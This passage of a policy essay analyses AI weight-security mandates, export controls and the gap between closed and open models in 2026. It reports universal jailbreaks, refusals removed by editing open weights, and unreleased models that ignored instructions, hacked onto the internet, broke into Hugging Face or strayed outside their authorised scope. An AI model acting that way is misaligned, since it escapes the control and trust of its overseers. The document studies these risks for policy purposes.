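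Anthropic and OpenAI would still have had to guard some weights, because both had released better models by then and the duty applies to each new model separately. A developer that stays ahead of open models always has at least one model to protect, often on the same network as its older ones. A developer whose best model is worse than an open one would benefit more from the exemption, since it could escape the security commitment entirely.

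### The June 2026 licence letters

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law in a new way, to restrict access to closed models whose weights had not gone abroad. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Straits Times, quotes the order from a copy of the letter. Mondaq gives the same terms and explains the legal grounds.

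Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from doing cybersecurity tasks. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), an Amazon researcher had found a way around those blocks and told officials about it through the company's chief executive. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and the order disproportionate. It couldn't screen out foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

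On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Four days later the department lifted its restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

None of this required Anthropic to protect its weights from theft. The officials were apparently concerned about what customers could do through Anthropic's ordinary service, which better weight security would not have changed. The first letter's closest thing to a security measure was its ban on access for Anthropic's own foreign employees, but this restricted access by nationality, whereas RAND and the EU Code recommend limiting access to people who need it.

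The department's legal basis is also uncertain. It cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and another to require licences when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. According to Mondaq, treating access to a model as an export is new for the department. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court to have the order struck down.

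If the department's reading is right, it can quickly cut off access to a leading closed model, since Anthropic disabled both of its models on the day of the letter. The department has no comparable power over an open-weight model, because the export rules don't cover published technology.

### Disclosure, testing and defence contracts

The United States appears to have no general federal duty to secure model weights. The measures below deal mostly with disclosure or testing, or apply only to certain companies.

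| Measure | Status | Main requirement | Does it require weight security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Only what the developer promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Only what the developer promises |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 | Binding on the Pentagon | Write security requirements for AI suppliers | Yes, but only through contracts |
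| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Government review before release | Unknown, because the text is secret |
| Remote Access Security Act | Pending in June 2026 | Let BIS control remote access | No |

Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations must publish a framework. It must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. Developers must then follow their framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law sets no minimum standard of security, so a developer that promises weak security and provides it has complied, although customers and journalists can read the promise and criticise it.

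California also requires developers to report certain serious incidents within 15 days. These include the theft of weights, but only if it leads to death or injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours. Such reports may help a government respond, but they arrive after the weights have been stolen.

Neither state exempts a closed model because a better open one exists. California's security item covers only unreleased weights, so it stops applying to a model once the developer publishes it. A large enough developer must still publish a framework and report on the model's risks. Like the EU, both states treat the risk of releasing a model separately from the security of a model its developer keeps.

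The defence act is closer to a true mandate. It directs the Pentagon to draw up security requirements for AI suppliers, including measures against theft and tampering, and to write them into contracts. The requirements apply only to developers that sell to the Pentagon, but those contracts can require a specific level of protection, which no American state law does.

The framework under Executive Order 14409 covers government testing of models before release. President Trump signed the order in early June 2026, and officials previewed the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that the framework left out open-weight models, though officials said they were considering adding them. Her report mentions no exception for Chinese models. Tech Brew suggested the omission might mean the administration wanted more American open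 models, after recent concern about Chinese ones.

The government decided not to publish the framework, on grounds of national security and because it would keep changing. Critics on both left and right objected. One accepted that the government might have good reasons to classify the tests, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Because the framework is secret, outsiders also can't check whether companies have to show how they protect the weights of a model under review.

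"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. On the day of the second letter to Anthropic, another developer announced it was releasing new models to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Mondaq reports that the company called this a short-term step. The company had good reason to agree, since the department had just shut down a competitor's models. Publishers of open models did not face such a review.

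### What companies promise when competitors don't follow

Some developers also account for competitors' behaviour in their own safety policies. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may lower its safeguards for a kind of dangerous capability if another developer releases a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer did and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

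OpenAI can easily stay more protective than a competitor that has published its weights, because almost any security is more than none. For weight security, the real limit is OpenAI's judgement about overall risk, which again depends on what a stolen model could do that the free one can't. The clause requires only that the open model has reached the same class of dangerous capability, whereas the EU exemption would require it to be better than OpenAI's.

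In its Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, in force since February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. That exception could apply even if every competitor kept its weights closed, because it depends on how close they are to Anthropic.

These clauses matter more now that California enforces what large developers write in their frameworks. A company can write an exception into the framework that the law makes it follow, and it can change the framework later if it publishes the new version with its reasons. California would have no ground to penalise a developer for using an exception it had disclosed. Article 55 of the AI Act leaves less room for such exceptions. A developer in the EU market can't lower its security below an adequate level just because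 a competitor has, although the Commission might consider the competitor's model when it decides what is adequate.

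## How much misuse does security prevent when a slightly weaker model is free?

A weight-security mandate prevents only the misuse that needs stolen weights. If criminals use a stolen model to break into a hospital's network, better security at the developer would have prevented the attack only if the criminals couldn't have carried it out with a model they could download. As open models improve, the mandate prevents less misuse, though the decline is faster for some crimes than for others.

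### Comparing a theft with a download

Researchers call the extra misuse that a model makes possible its marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) to help judge whether publishing weights is dangerous. They argued that showing a model gives harmful help isn't enough if a search engine gives the same help. In their method, the analyst starts with one threat, such as scam emails tailored to each victim. The analyst works out how much of it already happens and how well existing defences cope, then asks what the new model adds.

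A stolen model should be compared with the best model the thief could use without stealing anything. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that such baselines are often difficult to establish. The obvious baseline is a free download, but a criminal can also try to trick a closed model through its ordinary service. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals on many topics, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A working jailbreak lets someone misuse a closed model without stealing it, at least until the developer fixes the flaw or closes the account.

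Each better open model makes more crimes possible without stealing weights. The added risk from stolen weights can therefore fall even as total misuse grows.

### The lowest dike

In a 1983 paper, the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each citizen owns a slice of the coast and builds the dike along it. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so whoever builds least sets the protection for everyone, and the others gain nothing by building higher. In 2004, Hal Varian applied this "weakest link" case to computer systems and found that such a system's reliability depends on the party with the least to gain from extra effort relative to its cost.

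AI models have a separate weakest link at each level of ability:

protection at ability a = lowest security among all developers whose models reach a

Anyone can download an open model, so the public has no protection from misuse that the best open model makes possible, however well other developers guard their weights. Security can only prevent misuse that requires a more capable model. If only one developer has such a model, the public's protection from that misuse depends entirely on how well that developer secures its weights.

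If several closed developers have reached the same level of capability, the least secure one matters most, and the others have little reason to spend more on security than it does. This favors a common legal minimum over letting each developer choose its own security standard. It also limits what one country's mandate can do, because an equally capable closed developer abroad could be the least secure.

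Better security at one developer can prevent some thefts even when a competitor's is weaker, because not every thief seeks out the company with the worst security. A disgruntled employee who steals model weights, for example, would take them from their own employer.

### Putting a price on the gap

A simple formula shows how the benefit of a mandate depends on the capability gap:

yearly benefit = (r₀ − r₁) × h × max(0, G − d)

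Here r₀ is the number of thefts expected per year without the mandate, and r₁ is the number expected with it. h is the extra harm per month that criminals do with the stolen model, compared with what they would have done with a free one. G is the gap in months, and d is how many months the thief needs to put the model to use. If open models catch up before the thief is ready, the last term is zero and so is the benefit.

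The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a mandate costs $0.9 billion a year and cuts thefts from an average of one every five years to one every twenty. Suppose also that a stolen model does $2 billion of extra harm a month and that the thief needs one month to set it up.

| Gap | Months of extra misuse per theft | Yearly benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | $0.6 billion | −$0.3 billion |
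| 4 months | 3 | $0.9 billion | 0 |
| 6 months | 5 | $1.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 18 months | 17 | $5.1 billion | $4.2 billion |

With these inputs, the mandate breaks even at a gap of four months. Most 2026 estimates of the gap fall between three and eight months, so whether the mandate looks worthwhile could depend on which estimate is used.

The other inputs matter just as much. For a yearly cost C, the break-even gap is

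G* = d + C / ((r₀ − r₁) × h)

If the extra harm is $500 million a month instead of $2 billion, the mandate breaks even only at a gap of 13 months. If the harm is $6 billion a month, it breaks even at a gap of two months. If the mandate only cuts the theft rate from 0.20 to 0.15, it breaks even at a gap of ten months, even with harm at $2 billion a month.

The theft rates are the hardest inputs to defend, because there are too few known thefts to estimate them from.

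### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assumes that the thief steals the closed model on the day it is released. If the theft is equally likely on any day of a six-month gap, the yearly benefit falls from $1.5 billion to about $0.6 billion, and the break-even gap rises from four months to almost eight. But this correction is too large for a developer that releases a better model every few months, because a later thief can steal the newer model.

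Counting all of a thief's set-up time in d can mislead in the other direction. People who download an open model also need time to put it to use, so d should include only the extra time a thief needs. Hosting companies and volunteers do much of this work for everyone who uses an open model, whereas a thief must do it alone and in secret. But if both take a month, the thief keeps the full gap, and the mandate in the example breaks even at three months.

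Some thieves may lack the hardware to run a stolen model. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI rented cloud servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips. A gang that can't get such chips gains nothing from a large model's weights. Zhang recommends describing attackers by their money, equipment, organisation, technical skill, prior knowledge and patience, and a thief would need a fair amount of several of these. But a group able to rob a leading developer can probably also rent servers under a false name. The lack of hardware therefore protects mainly against amateurs, who were unlikely to steal the weights anyway.

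Amateurs could still benefit if the thief posted the weights online. The closed model would then be open, and h would have to cover everyone able to run it.

An unnoticed theft can also do more damage than a detected one. A developer that discovers a theft can warn likely victims, who then know they may need defenses before open models catch up. Detecting a theft therefore has some value even when it is too late to stop it, and the formula leaves this out.

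### Dangers that begin at a threshold

The formula also treats every month of the gap as equally harmful. But for some dangers, an extra month of progress adds no risk until a model can complete a crucial step, at which point the risk rises sharply.

Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that hacking may have such steps. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes an internal benchmark in which a model tries to take control of a running program. GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while neither GLM-5.2 nor Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on any. A thief would have gained nothing on those tasks by stealing Opus 4.6, however far ahead of open models it was on general tests.

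By one measure, most of what a criminal could have gained by stealing Claude Mythos Preview was available for free within five months of its announcement. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and GLM-5.3, which is free, came out in August. On ExploitBench, the test built from flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced complete attacks in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50.

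For a threshold danger, G should be the time between when the first closed model crosses the threshold and when the first open model does. Stolen weights could add a great deal to that danger during this period, but they add nothing before any model has crossed the threshold or after an open one has.

For terrorist groups, the relevant threshold may be whether a model can help with a step in making a biological weapon. The published evidence on this is thin, but some of it suggests that open models are barely behind closed ones. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on the practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting that such weapons would require. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that leading Chinese open models scored about the same. The best models were within five points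 of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

By that test, a terrorist group would have gained very little by stealing OpenAI's closed model. But a question-and-answer test may not cover the one step that stops a project.

### Why missing refusals narrow the difference

A thief might want a closed model for its capabilities, or because a stolen copy lacks the developer's filters. The second reason matters only if free models refuse to help.

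The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology tasks. According to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, the model was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks. But it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

CAISI's results are more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that had a plainly malicious purpose, such as help with sabotage, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks without giving a reason. The model also answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI's results are compatible with SaferAI's if SaferAI's tasks also left out any criminal purpose, as a real criminal probably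 would.

Refusals wouldn't stop a determined criminal, since users can remove them from a downloaded model. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by editing its weights, and the model kept most of its normal abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open text models that people have retrained to disable their safeguards.

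A criminal can therefore already download a capable model that won't refuse, so stealing a closed one adds only the difference in ability. If open models' refusals couldn't be removed, the thief would also gain freedom from refusals, and securing weights would prevent more misuse.

By the same reasoning, if open developers successfully filtered dangerous biology out of their training data, it would become more important to guard closed models, because a stolen one could give a terrorist knowledge that no open model had. Casper and colleagues note that this filtering has worked for some models but not for gpt-oss. They are less sure about filtering for hacking, where the skills for attack and defence overlap.

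### When a small difference in ability matters

Even if stolen and downloaded models are equally unguarded, supporters of a mandate can argue that the remaining difference in capability matters on the hardest tasks, which may include the most damaging attacks.

One reason is that small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like AISI's simulated network attack, and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has a 0.90³², or about 3%, chance of completing the attack. Raising the success rate per step to 95% raises that chance to 0.95³², or about 19%, which is almost six times as high.

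Real attacks don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because a model can retry some steps and a human can help with others. But in AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled.

Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 show a similar pattern. Baptista and Chen report that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in code, slightly above the 83.8% that Z.ai gave for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which requires turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 finished 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 finished 247. Nobody had independently verified these results, but Z.ai had little reason to exaggerate its model's weakness.

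The difference looks larger in tests by the security firm Irregular. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. The scenarios were not identical, so the results are only loosely comparable.

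These differences add almost nothing to h for a fraudster, who can manage with a free model. A ransomware gang trying to get through a well-defended network might gain much more. The $2 billion a month in the example is therefore more plausible for a model that makes difficult attacks possible than for one that is only slightly better at everything.

### What defenders can do with a delay

Open models will eventually cross any capability threshold that closed models have crossed, unless they stop improving or their developers stop publishing them. Weight security therefore only delays misuse that requires a model past such a threshold. Whether the delay reduces total harm depends on how defenders use the time.

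Suppose a closed model becomes able to attack some widely used software, and defenders need eight months to fix the software. Someone who stole the model's weights could start attacking after one month, while open models would reach the same ability after six.

| When defenders start | Harm if a thief takes the weights at once | Harm if the weights stay secure |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the closed model exists | 7 months (months 1 to 8) | 2 months (months 6 to 8) |
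| When attacks begin | 8 months (months 1 to 9) | 8 months (months 6 to 14) |

In the first row, security prevents five months of harm, matching the benefit formula. In the second it prevents none, because the same eight months of attacks happen later. If the defenders started at once and needed only five months, they would finish before the open model arrived, and the delay would prevent all the harm.

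Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, calls such intervals "adaptation buffers". In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that the cost of reaching a given ability falls quickly, so attempts to stop it from spreading will eventually fail. She proposes using the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability to strengthen society's defences. AISI similarly describes the gap between open and closed models as "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed ones.

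Developers can help defenders by giving them a model before anyone else. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Project Glasswing. The company kept its Mythos Preview model from the public but gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June. Such a scheme depends on weight security, because if criminals had stolen the model in April, they could have searched the same software for flaws at the same time as its defenders.

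### Did defenders use the time?

Some companies acted quickly with the restricted model. Anthropic's first report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the company's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Companies could also act quickly without the restricted model. Within three weeks of launching a security tool for business customers, Anthropic counted over 2,100 flaws patched with Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale.

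Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic noted that the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before disclosure had barely begun, and that it had probably missed some patches in its count. But several maintainers said they had no capacity to spare, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

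The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of these results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, the head start was smaller than Anthropic implied, because attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models they already had access to.

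More time didn't bring many more recorded fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks Anthropic's public list, which appears to cover open-source projects but not the partners' own code. Between 8 September, soon after GLM-5.3 came out, and 2 November, the list grew from 26,153 findings to 37,966, while fixes rose from 202 to 217.

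That is a fix rate of about 0.6%, but nobody has checked most of the findings. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted 5,276 published findings as real and distinct, which would make the fix rate about 4%. Some of the rest are false alarms. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and the other six described low-severity ones.

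Anthropic's list also leaves out some successes. Garrity found 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws that he could credit to Anthropic, about twice as many as the list marks as fixed. Attackers had exploited only two of them. He takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect few attacks if defenders had fixed the flaws before criminals found them, and his figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

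A patch doesn't end the danger either, because users still have to install it. Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one. Kumari reports that the model combined them into a working attack for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. Security researchers normally wait about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing the details, to give users time to update. If the patch takes most of the 90 days allowed, the whole process lasts over four months, as long as AISI's lower estimate of the gap in hacking ability.

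Open developers can also delay release briefly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the company worked with vetted security partners during that time. But maintainers took two weeks, on average, to patch just one serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found.

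The organisations with the least money and staff may gain the least from any delay. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings* that critical infrastructure providers find patching very difficult, and that it is unclear how much Glasswing will help people with fewer resources. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI similarly says that hospitals can't change their systems in a week, though a ransomware gang can change its tactics that quickly. If a hospital needs two years to replace a vulnerable system, keeping a closed model secure for five months delays the attack by five months but doesn't prevent it.

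## What do developers hold that no public model matches?

Researchers usually measure the gap between closed and open models from the day a developer releases a closed model. By then the developer may have had the model in-house for months, along with variants it never intends to sell. A thief inside the network could take any of these.

### Internal models and variants

*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists the kinds of models that developers use internally. The table follows that list and adds what a thief might gain from each.

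| What the developer holds | Why the developer has it | What it might add for a thief |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model | Testing isn't finished, or the developer has decided not to sell it | Abilities that no customer has yet |
| A version without refusals, known as "helpful-only" | Staff need to measure what the model can do at worst | Full use of the model's abilities from the first day |
| A variant tuned for hacking or biology | Vetted specialists use it, or staff use it to find the worst case | More skill in a dangerous field |
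| A model trained to misbehave, known as a "model organism" | Researchers study deception and cheating | A working example of hidden misbehaviour |
| A model with access to training systems | It writes research code or monitors other models | A way into the developer's next model |

Stealing a version of a model without refusals saves a thief little work, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, as people already do with open models. Extra ability is harder to add. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Cyber to be better at hacking than the ordinary GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.5 Cyber, announced three weeks later, mainly refuses less. OpenAI also restricts GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, because of biosecurity concerns, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Selected outsiders can use these models, but nobody can download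 them.

AISI tested what a leading model can do with its safeguards off. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, hardened it against attack and left no deliberate way in. The models had to take over the company's research systems without a login. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

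Models trained to misbehave needn't be especially capable, so they would be of little use to a criminal. But a rival state might study them to learn how to hide a fault in someone else's model.

A model with access to training systems is most dangerous while it runs on the developer's network. A stolen copy would lose that access, because the network grants the permissions and the weights don't contain them. An attacker who took control of the model inside the network could use its access to change research code or reach other models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that an insider might even make the model send its own weights to a foreign government.

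### Models that stayed in-house

Several developers had better models in 2026 than the ones they sold. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. Anthropic gave selected organisations access on 7 April, but most customers had to wait until June for the limited version, Fable 5.

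People disagreed about how far ahead Anthropic's Mythos models were. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that Mythos had broken into almost all of America's classified systems within hours. He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which declined to comment. But more than 100 security specialists wrote to the government that the models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of them regularly used other models, including open ones, for security work. Their letter, described in the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), asked officials to lift the restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down the danger.

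An unreleased OpenAI model made headlines for its mathematics in May 2026. In July the company disclosed that it had pulled the model back over safety concerns. Transformer reports that the model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. A day later OpenAI said that versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, together with a more capable pre-release model, had broken into Hugging Face.

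OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A shelved model still needs guarding, because its weights exist until the developer deletes them.

Unreleased models can also produce discoveries worth stealing. In December Anthropic said unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems used in encryption, though nobody could yet use the findings in a practical attack. Days later the NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems. In Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, Cloudflare's chief executive said his company had been briefed but couldn't yet give all the details. Someone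 who stole such a model might be able to repeat the work before others had changed their encryption.

These cases show that a developer can have a more capable model than the best one released. But outsiders can't infer a typical lead from them, because unreleased models mainly come to light when a company chooses to talk about them or something goes wrong.

### Adding the months before release

Suppose a developer uses a model internally for r months before releasing it, and an open model matches it g months after release. Someone who steals the weights on the first day of internal use gets

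exposure period = r + g

A thief who waits s months gets r + g − s.

For Mythos, February to June makes r four months. GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, came out in August. That makes g about two months, and the exposure period about six. The total doesn't depend on which date counts as the release:

| Date counted as the release | r | g | r + g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted launch, April | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
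| General release, June | 4 months | 2 months | 6 months |

Both numbers must be measured from the same release date. Adding the four months before June to the four months after April would count April to June twice and give a total of eight months.

Six months is rough and probably low, because GLM-5.3 hadn't quite caught up. The February date comes only from Anthropic.

A thief who stole the model on the day of its April launch would have had about four months before a public model matched it. A theft in February would have given the thief about six. In the earlier cost example, which used invented inputs, a security mandate only broke even with a four-month gap, but with a six-month gap its benefits exceeded its costs by $0.6 billion a year. A duty to secure the weights that began at release would miss the months when they were most valuable.

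If the developer never releases the model, r has no end date, and the exposure period runs from the theft until an open model catches up. OpenAI's mathematics model, for instance, had been in use for at least two months when the company pulled it back.

Holding a model back lengthens the total if open developers learn partly from released models' answers, because the delay slows them too and the stolen copy stays ahead for longer. If they would have caught up in August anyway, a later release only moves months from g to r. Defenders are also worse off before release, unless the developer gives them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

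Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts the general gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. That is longer than most published measurements. He may have been counting unreleased models, which he is better placed to know about than outsiders, but he also runs a company that benefits from being thought well ahead.

### What a rival state could gain

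In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named the restricted US models Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. His concern gives his ministry a motive to study the models, but it isn't evidence that the ministry has tried to steal them.

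American developers say they expect such attempts. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that when Anthropic registered to sell shares in October, it warned investors about state hackers, people taking jobs under false identities, and outsiders pressuring employees to share data. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI developers have responded by recruiting from American intelligence agencies.

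A state's developers could build on a stolen model as well as use it. They could skip the long first training run and go straight to post-training, as Z.ai did when it built GLM-5.3 on the base model of GLM-5.2. If the stolen base model were stronger than their own, they would start from a higher level. They could also train their own models on the stolen model's answers without paying for access or risking a ban.

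A copy would also help an attacker look for weaknesses. SecurityWeek gives the example of a bank's fraud-detection model, whose weights could reveal how it catches fraud and how to get past it. The same approach could work against a model that guards a computer network. The attacker could try any number of inputs on the copy without the developer seeing, then use only the successful ones on the original. Knowing the model's weaknesses would keep some value even after open models became equally capable, as long as someone still relied on the original.

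Some attackers may want to change the weights instead of copying them. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* warns that altered weights can make a model perform worse or expose its users to targeted attacks. Limiting how fast data can leave a building doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only needs to send a small change in. A developer has to control who can write to the file and check that nobody has altered it. Thiergart described this kind of sabotage, and it doesn't depend on the capability gap.

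### Using AI to build AI

A stolen model could also do AI research for the thief. The value of that depends on how much AI already speeds up such research, and most of the evidence on this comes from the developers.

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company also tests how much its models can speed up the training of another AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Live Trading News' *AI Is Now Building AI and Quantum Systems*, written for a company that sells security services, quotes these figures from Anthropic's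 report *When AI builds itself*. According to Transformer, OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write internal code grew a hundredfold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster research itself has become. Anthropic notes that its speed-up test is a benchmark and not a gain in real training. Merged code is also a measure of activity, and more code doesn't always mean more progress. Even if coding really did become eight times as fast, researchers would still have to choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results. If coding takes up a fraction p of the work and becomes s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

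1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If coding is half the work of research and becomes eight times as fast, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research. Coding's real share of the work is unknown, and it will fall if AI speeds up coding more than everything else.

Amodei says AI can't yet build its own successor, though he thinks it may be able to soon. He has a commercial reason to stress how much Claude can do, but also a reason not to exaggerate to investors, because Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq in November.

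A thief would also need computing power. OpenAI expected to run the automated research "intern" it planned for late 2026 on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A state with few chips could steal such a system and still be unable to run thousands of copies.

Even so, weight security matters to any attempt to slow this kind of research. Since November, Anthropic has waited 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build more capable ones. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the rule, and Tech Trenches adds that safety and security research are exempt. Someone who stole the model wouldn't wait, and could use it for AI research before Anthropic did. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer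 wait 60 to 90 days, which would give a thief a longer head start.

### The security record

Outsiders have reached developers' systems several times, although none of the incidents below is a known theft of weights.

| Date | What happened | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system | Information about its technology |
| March 2026 | Anthropic misconfigured the system that manages its web content | Early information about Mythos Preview |
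| March 2026 | Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool | Code |
| April 2026 | An online group entered through an Anthropic contractor | Use of Mythos Preview |
| September 2026 | Participants in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT | Access, gained in a search for flaws |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the first four. Rao (2026) reports the last in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. This last one is the least worrying because companies run such programmes to find flaws before criminals do.

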